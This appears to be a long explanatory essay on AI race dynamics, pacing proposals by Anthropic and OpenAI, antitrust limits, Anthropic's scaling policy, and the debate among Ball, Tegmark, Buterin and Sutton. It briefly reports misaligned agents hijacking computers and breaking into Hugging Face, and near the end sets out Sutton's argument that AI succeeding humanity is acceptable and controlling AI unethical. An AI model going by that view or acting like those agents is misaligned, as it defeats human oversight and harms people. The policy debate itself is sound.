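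The two papers disagree mainly about whether one state's caution makes a catastrophe less likely. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that breaks a joint pause between equals raises the risk from zero to about 12%, so a state that fears catastrophe has a good reason to keep to the pause. In Tan's model, the rival takes the same gamble whether or not the state holds back. The Roussel model fits a period in which both sides can still choose to stop, which inspections might prolong, while Tan's fits a late stage at which the other side can't or won't. Tan accepts that verification can slow a race during development but expects it to become unstable near the end, when a participant may be tempted to break the agreement.

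The Roussel model also casts doubt on the plan to protect a slowdown by widening America's lead. Suppose the leading state would win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice, with the other numbers unchanged. The leader should pause, whatever its rival does, once C passes about 1.4. But the trailing state should break a joint pause unless C is at least 3.6, compared with 1.6 when the two states are level. Chip controls could therefore make a pause safer for Washington but less attractive to Beijing.

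Tan also predicted that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because the prize for winning would remain. The Hugging Face attack came two months later. OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed some training since then, which Tan's model gave no reason to expect, but Anthropic kept releasing stronger models throughout the autumn.

### What the chief executives propose

Company leaders were discussing a joint slowdown long before that attack. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of an agreed limit on how fast frontier capability could grow each year, backed by a new organisation. It also suggested an international authority, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect systems and require audits.

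In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt but also calls it reckless to build AI too fast. He had become convinced that companies must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that within 6 to 12 months misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

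His plan began with embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek a global arrangement that included authoritarian states. This order makes sense because a company has more reason to slow down when it can trust reports about its rivals. So far the evaluators have had less access than the plan requires. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that companies have withheld the full access an employee would have, partly to protect the companies' intellectual property.

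By 30 November Amodei wanted Congress to act, since only a law could make every company comply. According to UA.News, he considered two ways to control the pace directly, in addition to the waiting period before a company uses a much stronger model to build the next one. A law could cap the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, or it could block the training or use of models above certain capability levels until safety had improved enough. He prefers the block, and would leave the exact levels to a regulator. The advantage of a block is that a company can get past it by doing safety work, but only if the regulator can tell good safety work from bad.

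He also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety had not improved enough by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller experiments continued, which will recover some of the lost time.

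Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. In a filing on 26 October, the company had also told investors about a delay of more than a month, so the delay was not news on 30 November. The blog still concludes that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement to investors would carry legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Investors clearly didn't panic, but the rise doesn't prove that they liked the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

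Anthropic decided by itself to delay for at least six weeks, and OpenAI paused training in September without waiting for its rivals. Both decisions are evidence against the claim that no company can slow alone. But if American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, six weeks could use up much of a lead, and a year would use up all of it. A company may therefore be willing to slow alone for a few weeks but want an agreement before slowing for longer, an option that the game with only two choices leaves out.

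OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, use their September pause to argue for common standards. They write that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that they have to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards. They go further than Amodei in wanting limits on how far AI may exceed people, because even perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They would raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control to it, and they want every frontier company to make the same commitment.

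Their first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures and thresholds of this kind in an essay on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The proposed measure is perplexity, which is lower for models that predict text better. A model that always rates ten continuations of a text as equally likely has a perplexity of 10. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki concedes that companies' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its scores on its private code, so outsiders can't verify them.

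| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | A regulator, under federal law | Developers, by agreement |
| What to measure | Capability levels that the regulator chooses | Perplexity, alongside other evaluations |
| Who checks | Government agencies, licensed auditors and embedded evaluators | Not specified |
| What happens to a company that breaks the rules | The regulator can block training or use | Not specified |

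The proposals are compatible, and Amodei has welcomed OpenAI's perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure. But OpenAI's plan mostly gives companies more confidence in one another, while Amodei's also makes racing less profitable. OpenAI's plan might be enough if the companies are in an assurance game, but if the payoff for racing alone is 12, only something like Amodei's can work, and even that would not bind a Chinese company. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI itself called in September for international standards to solve collective action problems, in which everyone gains from cooperation but each has a reason to defect. The November essay gives governments no specific role and leaves out the inspections that the company suggested in 2023.

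### What antitrust law may forbid

Amodei warned in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. Antitrust law is probably the main obstacle. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output, but they weigh the benefits and harms of others, such as agreements on common technical standards.

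A pact in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to train nothing above a certain level for six months would look a lot like an agreement to limit output, and good intentions might not make it legal. In a 1978 antitrust case, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe structures, but the court held that competitors can't justify such a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. The argument for slowing AI together is close to the one the court rejected, although no court appears to have ruled on such an agreement.

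Other kinds of cooperation carry less risk:

- Companies may jointly ask the government for rules, even ones that would benefit them, so the July statement is probably safe.
- Each company may delay its own training, publish its own perplexity scores or admit evaluators, as long as it decides independently.
- Common safety tests are probably lawful if each company remains free to decide what to build and when.

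The legal risk grows when companies agree on a ceiling for capability or a date to resume training. Even a public offer to slow down if rivals do the same could look like an invitation to an illegal agreement. If companies jointly refused to deal with a rival that broke the pact, that might be an unlawful boycott, and no court would enforce an illegal pact. Companies would therefore face almost no penalty for breaking a private agreement, and it could hold only if they were in an assurance game, where each prefers to keep the agreement as long as the others do.

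A law like the one Amodei wants would avoid most of these antitrust problems, because a company that obeys a statute isn't making an agreement with its competitors. Congress could also exempt a pacing agreement from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already gives competitors a defence against antitrust claims when they join certain government-sponsored voluntary agreements, though an American defence would not protect them from European competition law. Amodei suggested voluntary coordination in September partly because laws take so long to pass, but the kinds of coordination most likely to slow frontier AI development may also need the government's permission.

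## The case for building AI inside a safety-minded company

Until governments pass such a law, people who fear AI have to decide where to work. Some very worried people have chosen Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, because they think they can reduce the risk more from inside a careful frontier company than from outside. This claim goes further than the excuse that somebody else would build AI anyway, which shows at most that working at such a company does no harm.

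### The steps of the argument

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Somebody will build powerful AI even if the careful companies stop | Empirical: a forecast |
| 2. The outcome will be safer if careful people build the leading models | Empirical: cause and effect |
| 3. Leading gives a company access to frontier models, influence over other companies and credibility with governments | Empirical: partly checkable against the record so far |
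| 4. These gains outweigh the harm the company does by speeding up the race | Empirical: very hard to measure |
| 5. A worried person can do more good inside than elsewhere | Empirical: the answer varies from person to person |
| 6. People may help to impose a deadly risk on others if that makes the risk smaller | Moral |

Evidence can't settle the sixth step, and a deontologist may reject it whatever the numbers are.

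Amodei defends the second step by listing what developers control, such as how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He also thinks well-built AI will be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly.

For the third step, Amodei relies on what he calls a "Race to the Top": one company shows that a responsible practice is affordable, and market pressure makes the others copy it. Many recruits join Anthropic because of such a practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice, though this is his own account of his success. Zvi likes the mechanism but points out that candidates may praise a practice mainly to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits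 want.

Amodei admits that the fourth step involves a tension. A leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Zvi objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety practices. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are woefully inadequate.

How much being in the lead matters is also in dispute. After the White House accord in September, Anthropic said "you can't do safety from second place". In November, Amodei wrote that the Race to the Top still works for a company that is behind, but less powerfully. If he is right, Anthropic could give up some of its lead without losing its reason to exist.

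### Joe Carlsmith's decision

Joe Carlsmith worked for almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, where he wrote about AI systems that seek power or deceive their developers. Carlsmith (2025) explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he took a job helping to write the document describing how Anthropic's model Claude should behave.

He puts the probability that this technology destroys humanity's entire future in double digits, but gives no exact figure. He thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will cause human extinction or disempowerment, or play an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face this. He also thinks no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He spent a year writing up the best plan he knows, which is to either get lucky or have weaker AI systems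 solve the problem, and thinking it through made him more pessimistic.

He gives several reasons for joining anyway. The work suits his background, and he wants to see how his abstract ideas about alignment fare in practice. He concedes that most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much. But a system could do great harm while obeying, just as King Midas's food turned to gold because his wish was granted exactly as he stated it. Good instructions may also make it harder for people to misuse AI to seize power.

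Carlsmith also thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. A frontier company can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models, publish what it finds, set an example for the industry and support regulation or a pause with unusual authority. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he is wary of any account in which Anthropic does these things at a crippling cost to its business. This is a large exception, because having a careful company in the lead matters most when caution is expensive.

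He thinks an individual employee's work can still be worthwhile even if Anthropic does more harm than good, and gives two of its safety researchers, Hubinger and Ethan Perez, as examples. On the usual view, joining an organisation strengthens whatever it does, good or bad, but someone whose work pushes in a different direction could be an exception.

His doubts about the company are quite specific:

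- He is much more worried about misalignment than he thinks the typical person at Anthropic is, and would plausibly push harder for regulation.
- Anthropic used to have secret agreements that barred departing staff from criticising it, which he calls bad.
- Some early investors seem to have got the impression that Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier. If it did promise and then broke its word, he would trust its other safety commitments less.
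- So many safety researchers already work there that one more may add to groupthink, and the field would suffer badly if the company went wrong.

He negotiated the freedom to write about AI without the company's approval, except when writing about his own work there, and says he will consider leaving if he can't speak. In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he accepts that owning Anthropic shares would give him a conflict of interest, but says he will take them for now.

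Carlsmith's view of political restraint is closer to MIRI's than his job at Anthropic suggests. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify the risk of building it. He thinks even an entirely selfish person would be better off waiting a few years. The only justification he finds viable is that someone else may build it first. He therefore supports a global, enforceable halt until scientists understand far better how to build it safely, and thinks a wiser world would not let Anthropic or any other company try today. He had not signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence because he was unsure what kind of public support a safe technology should need, but he said he might still sign.

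Carlsmith nevertheless rejects the view that Anthropic should shut down now. One argument for shutting down is that each company should act as it wants every company to act. He replies that some competitors say they will charge ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic can't choose as if it were choosing for them too. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

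One reader thought the essay made an excellent case for turning the job down, and that Carlsmith could achieve more by working for an international treaty. This objection addresses the weakest part of Carlsmith's case. He says that much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more good elsewhere, but he chooses not to explain his thinking about that, so nobody else can check the fifth step, though it may well hold for him.

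### What the argument implies for politics

People who accept the argument will judge a law partly by which developer it leaves in the lead. A law that slows every competitor equally lets the careful company keep its lead, but one that slows only that company, or only its country, may let a less careful developer overtake it.

Suppose a careful American company finishes each generation of models three months before its nearest American rival and five months before its nearest Chinese one. A law then makes American companies wait two months before using a new model to build the next. The lead over the American rival stays at three months. The lead over the Chinese company falls to three months after one generation and one month after two, and in the third generation the Chinese company pulls ahead. Export controls that slow the Chinese company by two months a generation would keep the lead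 at five months, so supporters of the argument have reason to want both measures.

Amodei's politics mostly fit this pattern. He wants binding rules for all companies at or near the frontier, supports export controls and opposes a pause. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies based in China, at some cost to its revenue. But some of his positions don't obviously protect anyone's lead. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he would let regulators extend the waiting period, let states go further than federal law in many areas and keep companies liable for negligence even when they have followed the rules.

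Someone can accept this argument and still want a global halt, as Carlsmith does. Amodei thinks people can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Carlsmith sees no adequate plan for building it safely, so he would welcome a rule that stopped every developer, including the careful ones. Without that rule, he considers working at Anthropic a second-best choice.

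Soares, writing as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, does not claim to know whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because one can do it more safely than others. He is sure that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary, and he thinks Amodei has fallen short of this duty. According to Soares, when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject.

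The complaint is relevant to the third step, because credibility with governments reduces the risk only if the company uses it. Carlsmith concedes that a company in Anthropic's position should choose carefully when to raise the alarm, since people may stop listening if it does so too often. But that is a poor reason to avoid a direct question about extinction.

### From a pledge to pause to a published plan

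The second step assumes that the people leading AI development are careful. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing and releasing stronger models, is the longest record of how the company weighs caution against competition.

The first version, published in September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls this the only part of the document that bound the company. Critics later accused Anthropic of gradually weakening the policy. After one change, its protections no longer had to guard against theft of a model by employees who already had access to the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Carlsmith thought in 2025 that such changes might be reasonable, but that they showed the limits of relying on voluntary policies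 as competition grew.

In February 2026, three months after his essay, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the pledge. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the main change is that Anthropic no longer promises not to release potentially unsafe models if someone else has done so first. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world is no safer if one company pauses while the others keep moving fast.

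Anthropic also reviewed what the policy had achieved and found mixed results. The policy had led it to develop somewhat stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted frameworks of their own, and California and New York had written the idea into law with SB 53 and the RAISE Act. These frameworks and laws are better evidence for the Race to the Top than Amodei's story about recruits, because anyone can read them. But the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and governments had moved very slowly.

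Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details* describes what took the pledge's place:

- Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it can change but will try not to make less ambitious.
- Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and what it has done about them.
- The chief executive, the chief science officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors, can each veto a big advance in capabilities.
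- The policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks every company should have to do.

Zvi thinks the plan depends on trust, because Anthropic can rewrite all of it at any time. He finds the separate lists especially awkward, because if the second list describes what would keep the world safe, a company that does less is, by its own account, not doing enough.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it had made the earlier commitments, argued for the change. He thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. A reader discussing Carlsmith's essay quotes an interview in which Karnofsky gives his personal view of when an AI company should stop. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would want no part in building it. If nobody could tell whether it was dangerous, his decision would depend on whether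 a pause would persuade governments and rivals to act, or whether they would laugh at the "safety doomers" and carry on.

Kaplan's reasoning follows from the first step. If others will build dangerous AI anyway, a careful company that pauses alone gives up its lead for little benefit. But this was also true in 2023, so either Anthropic had expected its rivals to make similar pledges or it had not thought the promise through. Zvi thanks the company for announcing the change openly but says it broke promises people had relied on. Anyone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pledge now has a weaker reason to be there. Rivals also have less reason to believe the next pledge, which matters for any agreement to slow down together.

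Anthropic has shown some restraint since then, though no pledge required it. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its model Mythos from February to June, and that the delay had probably used up much of a lead of several months. The postponed pretraining and the 14-day wait came later. A sceptic can reply that Anthropic chose the length of each delay and decides which research counts as safety work during the 14 days. The old pledge at least gave outsiders a standard for judging the company.

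### The LessWrong critique

On 29 November, the day before Amodei published his proposals, the LessWrong user CA23 (2026) posted *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique that infers the company's strategy from its actions. On this reading, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It will then pause and use its lead to do alignment research. Finally, it will let AI improve itself rapidly and gamble on a pivotal act, a single action that permanently changes the world's situation, such as preventing anyone else from building dangerous AI. This strategy is close to Alexander's Plan C but ends more aggressively.

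CA23 calls the strategy deeply flawed, but defends it first on six grounds:

1. Lasting safety from existential risk is very hard to achieve, and few other plans for getting there are fully worked out.
2. If the risk of misalignment is negligible, the strategy might be the best one available.
3. People today are not very moral, which could be a motive for Anthropic to gather power.
4. Anthropic's models plainly misbehave less in ordinary ways than OpenAI's do.
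5. Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.
6. Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

The last two points are parts of the third step, and the adoption of safety frameworks elsewhere supports the sixth. The fourth is some evidence that Anthropic is careful, but it doesn't show that the same methods would work on an AI far more capable than people. Someone like Carlsmith, who thinks the risk is large, can't rely on the second. The third should make even supporters uneasy, because a company that distrusts everyone else's morals can easily use that distrust to justify keeping power.

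CA23's first objection is that Anthropic probably won't have much of a lead, perhaps less than a month. Habryka doubted that even 6 to 12 months would be enough, and if the lead is only a few weeks, the pause in the middle of the strategy would hardly matter. The six-week delay that Amodei announced the next day is also longer than the whole lead CA23 expects, so Anthropic may be using up time now that, under the strategy, it should save for the most dangerous moment.

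Amodei rejects this description of his strategy, writing that the Race to the Top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The company's conduct fits either account, since both require it to stay at the frontier. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces a list by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin of actions that are hard to reconcile with the call to slow down, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing custom chips, heavy spending on automating AI research and the weaker scaling policy. Amodei answers that the deals, the chips and the research spending are ordinary business that predates his call to slow down, and that the company needed more flexibility in its policy. He also lists things Anthropic did for safety over the past year to its own disadvantage, which he thinks far outweigh Calvin's examples.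 These include the delay to Mythos, support for SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and strict safeguards against biological weapons.

Zvi accepts that many of these had significant downsides, although he thinks Anthropic had little choice in several cases. His verdict depends on how hard alignment is. If careful engineering and good intentions can solve it, Anthropic has some faults to fix but could plausibly succeed. If alignment is much harder than that, Anthropic may not be good enough even if it is the best of the frontier companies.

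### Who else would do the job

We can test the fourth and fifth steps with an invented example. Mara, a safety researcher who fears extinction, has a job offer from a careful frontier company. Her safety work there would reduce extinction risk by 10 small units. It would also speed up the race by making the company's models more useful. That would raise the risk by 4 units, or by 12 if her methods proved commercially valuable.

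Mara's effect depends on what happens if she declines the job. An equally able researcher who doesn't worry about extinction might speed up the race as much as she would but do only 6 units of safety work, because they would neglect the worst dangers. A less able one might do 4 units and speed up the race half as much. The table compares the risk if she takes the job with the risk if she declines it.

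| If Mara declines, the job goes to | Her work adds little speed | Her work adds much speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 units lower | 2 units higher |
| An equally able researcher who isn't worried | 4 units lower | 4 units lower |
| A less able researcher who isn't worried | 4 units lower | No change |
| An equally able researcher who is just as worried | No change | No change |

If an equally able person would replace her, Mara needn't blame herself for speeding up the race, because the replacement would speed it up as much. But she also can't take credit for all 10 units of safety work. People who defend these jobs sometimes assume that someone else would have done the harm but not the good. They need a reason for treating the two differently, such as Halberstadt's claim about indifferent replacements.

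The table leaves out what Mara would do if she turned the job down. If she could reduce the risk by 5 units at a non-profit or in government, she should take the company's offer in only one of the eight cases, the one where nobody else would fill the job and her work adds little speed. The table also leaves out where the other candidate goes. If Mara takes the job and the unworried researcher joins a rival and speeds up its work by 4 units, her gain of 4 units disappears.

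The same test applies to Anthropic as a whole. Suppose its example and research lower the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points, and each extra month to prepare would lower it by half a point. If competition from Anthropic has brought superintelligence forward by six months, the two effects cancel out. If it has brought superintelligence forward by a year, the company has raised the risk by 3 points overall. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. But if Amodei is right about the value of an extra year or two of alignment research, any time lost because of Anthropic's success was very valuable.

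Carlsmith adds that imagining the world without Anthropic also means imagining its staff working elsewhere. If its safety researchers had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made that company more careful, or had little influence and helped it move faster. Many could have gone to universities, governments or non-profits, where they would have had worse access to frontier models but added less to the AI race. Carlsmith thinks the world would still be worse off without Anthropic, though he warns that the thought experiment can mislead because the company has drawn so much talent from elsewhere.

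## The case against government limits among people who accept the risk

Carlsmith works at a frontier company and would still welcome a law that stopped every developer, including his employer. Other people who think AI could kill or displace humanity would not welcome one. Some expect such a law to result in tyranny, and others expect it to let a more reckless country take the lead or leave the world with weaker defences. A few don't think AI replacing humanity would be a loss.

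Some people who make these arguments support some rules. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan before he joined OpenAI, supports SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and signed the July statement on pacing. He objects mainly to measures that let a small group decide what everyone else may build.

### Tyranny

Ball made this case in late 2025 in a debate with Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, about the institute's call for a ban on superintelligence. In The Cognitive Revolution's recording of the debate, *Superintelligence*, he argues that any workable legal definition of superintelligence would cover systems that people want, such as one that solves the great open problems of mathematics. In practice, he thinks, the government would end up banning the model after next. But nobody can find out whether that model is safe without building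 at least large parts of it, so the government would have to authorise some group to do so, and that group would have a monopoly on the technology. If governments cooperated, they might form what Ball calls a "global governmental cartel".

Tegmark replied that a law needn't define superintelligence. An agency like the one that approves medicines could list the harms society won't accept, he said, and companies would have to show that their models don't cause them. In response, Ball imagined a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote in public on whether each new frontier model was likely to take over the world. He wouldn't support that law, but it wouldn't worry him much, because he would expect all nine justices to clear the model. He worries more that a panel of union representatives and other interested parties, given a vaguer task, might block a good model because it would eliminate jobs.

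Tegmark conceded that approval could get very political. He said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case that its model won't overthrow the US government. This would address much of Ball's worry about vague tasks, provided that later legislators don't widen the requirement, but the monopoly problem would remain because somebody still has to build a dangerous model to test it.

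The two men also disagree about how large the danger is. Asked for his p(doom), Ball said 0.01%, a figure he later said he had made up on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if governments do nothing. Tegmark wanted "a permanent 1984" to count as doom, so he might agree that a lasting tyranny would be as bad as extinction. On that assumption, someone who believes Ball's figure should reject even a perfect ban if it raised the chance of tyranny by one in 5,000. Someone who puts extinction at 10%, and expects a ban to halve it, should accept up to five extra percentage points of tyranny risk. Fear of tyranny therefore counts most among people who think an AI takeover is possible but very unlikely. Belrose, who thought permanent, extreme inequality more likely than an AI takeover, is another example.

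Ball fears powerful companies too. He told 80,000 Hours that an OpenAI worth $50 trillion would be a really big problem, and compared it to the family-owned conglomerates that dominate South Korea's economy. Open-source models might spread that power more widely, and he worries that early regulation could cripple them, though he admits that open source might also be terrible. Because he is so unsure, and because rules tend to stay in place long after the assumptions behind them have failed, he wants governments to take only small steps until they understand the technology better.

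If governments wait, the law may arrive too late. In 2024, Ball opposed SB 1047, California's earlier bill on frontier AI. About a month after the bill's final amendments, OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1, which convinced him that AI would improve much faster than he had expected. He changed his mind quickly, but California took another year to pass SB 53.

People who share Ball's fear of concentrated power can reach different conclusions about regulation, depending on whether they fear the regulator or the company more. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accept that recent advances may have made it more likely that a rogue AI will wipe out humanity. But they think the people who control AI are a greater and more urgent danger than rogue AI, and that the rules industry leaders were then proposing would entrench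 those leaders' power. They instead want stronger public institutions and a precautionary approach, and they ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wants godlike AI.

### A foreign lead

Many politicians say that limits at home would let China win, but most of them don't say that AI could end humanity. Amodei, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, also fears that authoritarian states would take the lead, but he uses this to argue against a halt, not against all regulation.

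Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, signed the call for a ban on superintelligence but admits that a ban in a single country poses competitive risks that "aren't easily hand-waved away". Some people would ban superintelligence in the United States whatever China did. Amodei differs from them mostly because he expects that another government would then build it, leaving the world worse off.

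Tegmark rejects the forecast because he thinks people confuse two races. In one, countries compete for economic and military power by building AI tools that they can control. In the other, which he calls a "suicide race", they compete to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He expects China to compete hard in the first race but stay out of the second, because the Communist Party would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. If he is right, America would give up very little by banning uncontrollable systems, but it could still lose its lead in useful tools if it capped all large models.

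His evidence is thin. According to Tegmark, Elon Musk warned senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a Chinese superintelligence would end up running China instead of the Communist Party, and China introduced its first AI regulations within about a month. The story is second-hand, and China already had rules on recommendation algorithms and AI-generated media. Labenz adds that the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, signed the call for a ban, but the executive doesn't represent the Chinese government.

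Tegmark also supplies a good objection to his own view. When Ball doubted that any American company would release a model that seemed likely to overthrow the government, Tegmark replied that the makers of thalidomide wouldn't have sold it either if they had known it caused severe birth defects. (He says it harmed over 100,000 American babies, but American regulators refused to approve it, and most of the roughly 10,000 affected children were born elsewhere. That history supports testing before sale better than his version does.) A Chinese government that badly wants to stay in control could make the same mistake. To avoid it, the government would have to recognise an uncontrollable system before building it, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

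### Defence without central control

Buterin distrusts careful companies that race for a lead, and he is also wary of putting anyone else in sole charge of AI. His alternative is d/acc (decentralised, democratic and differential defensive acceleration). Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, wants people to speed up technologies that are more useful for protection than for attack, such as air filtering, faster vaccines against engineered diseases, and software that is much harder to hack. People would hold these defences themselves instead of relying on a central protector who might turn on them. Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, discuss the related idea of "sanctuary technology", which is meant to keep people safe without reducing their freedom.

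Whether wide access to strong AI is safer than central control depends on how well the defences work. Suppose, for example, that five companies have all the strong AI, and each has a 1% chance of using it to seize power over ten years. Nobody else has comparable AI to resist with, so the total risk is about 5%. Now suppose that 10,000 groups have strong AI, and each has a 0.01% chance of attempting something equally bad. The chance that at least one tries is 63%, but the others can use their own AI for defence.

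| Share of attempts that the defences stop | Chance of a catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| 80% | 18% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 99% | 1% |

With these numbers, spreading AI widely is safer only if the defences stop more than about 95% of attempts. Someone who expects attackers to keep their advantage over defenders will prefer to limit AI to a few holders and watch them closely.

The defences also have to be ready in time. People have often fixed the problems one technology caused by inventing a better one, but they can't do this if the first problem kills everyone. An air filter protects against a virus, but not against an AI that finds a method of attack the filter's designers never considered. Many defensive skills also help attackers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used the skill defenders need to find software flaws before criminals do. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that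 he is very wary of speeding up military technology, even though Ukraine has cheaply destroyed much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet with hardly any navy, because people can use the same technology in a different war a year later.

Funding is another difficulty for defensive acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours, one start-up investor offered founders a 12-week programme inspired by the idea, with an option to invest $250,000 in each company. That is far less than frontier companies spend on computing power.

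Buterin doesn't claim that defence will be enough. Bitcoinist's report on his essay quotes him warning that "we can't just accelerate the good" if people want to avoid destruction or an irreversible trap. He favours legal liability for harm done by AI. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need new signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the bodies couldn't use them to shut down rivals and spare friends. This limit is far more drastic than Amodei's waiting period, but it gives officials less discretion over individual companies, and Buterin's disagreement with regulators is mostly over who should have that discretion.

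### Replacement as an acceptable outcome

Ball, Amodei and Buterin base their objections on whether limits would work and what harm they would do. In the earlier formula, they dispute p1, q and the drawbacks of the measure. They would lose their main reasons to oppose a law against superintelligence if it were certain to work, bound every country and had no drawbacks, such as creating a power that someone could abuse or restricting defensive research. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, could still object to such a law, because he doesn't accept that the outcome it prevents would be a loss.

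Sutton isn't predicting a massacre. He has called people who fear AI doom "out of line", according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. But he does expect AI, or people augmented by it, to take over from humanity as it now is. He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons in 2025:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
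2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

These are all forecasts, and Patel agreed with every one. They don't show that anyone should welcome the result, or even that governments shouldn't delay it. Most people take antibiotics when they need them, even though they know they will die eventually.

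Sutton thinks the universe is moving from beings that reproduce without understanding how they work to beings that others have designed. He considers this change as great as the appearance of life and thinks people should be proud of it. He says people can choose whether to regard the new beings as humanity's offspring or as strangers. He also objects to controlling them on moral grounds. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves.

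His political views follow quite directly from this. In a 2025 speech reported by BetaKit, he grouped controls on speech with limits on computing power, letters calling for a pause and even efforts to align AI with people's goals, and said that fear drives all of them. He would prefer people and machines to pursue their own goals and cooperate where both gain, though he admitted that humans often "suck" at cooperation.

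Patel replied that kinship doesn't make successors good. Nazis were human, he said, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing them power. He would want to know what kind of change was coming before agreeing to it, and to give AI sound values, as parents try to do for their children. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. He also thought it rather entitled of people to expect the future to go their way because they were here first.

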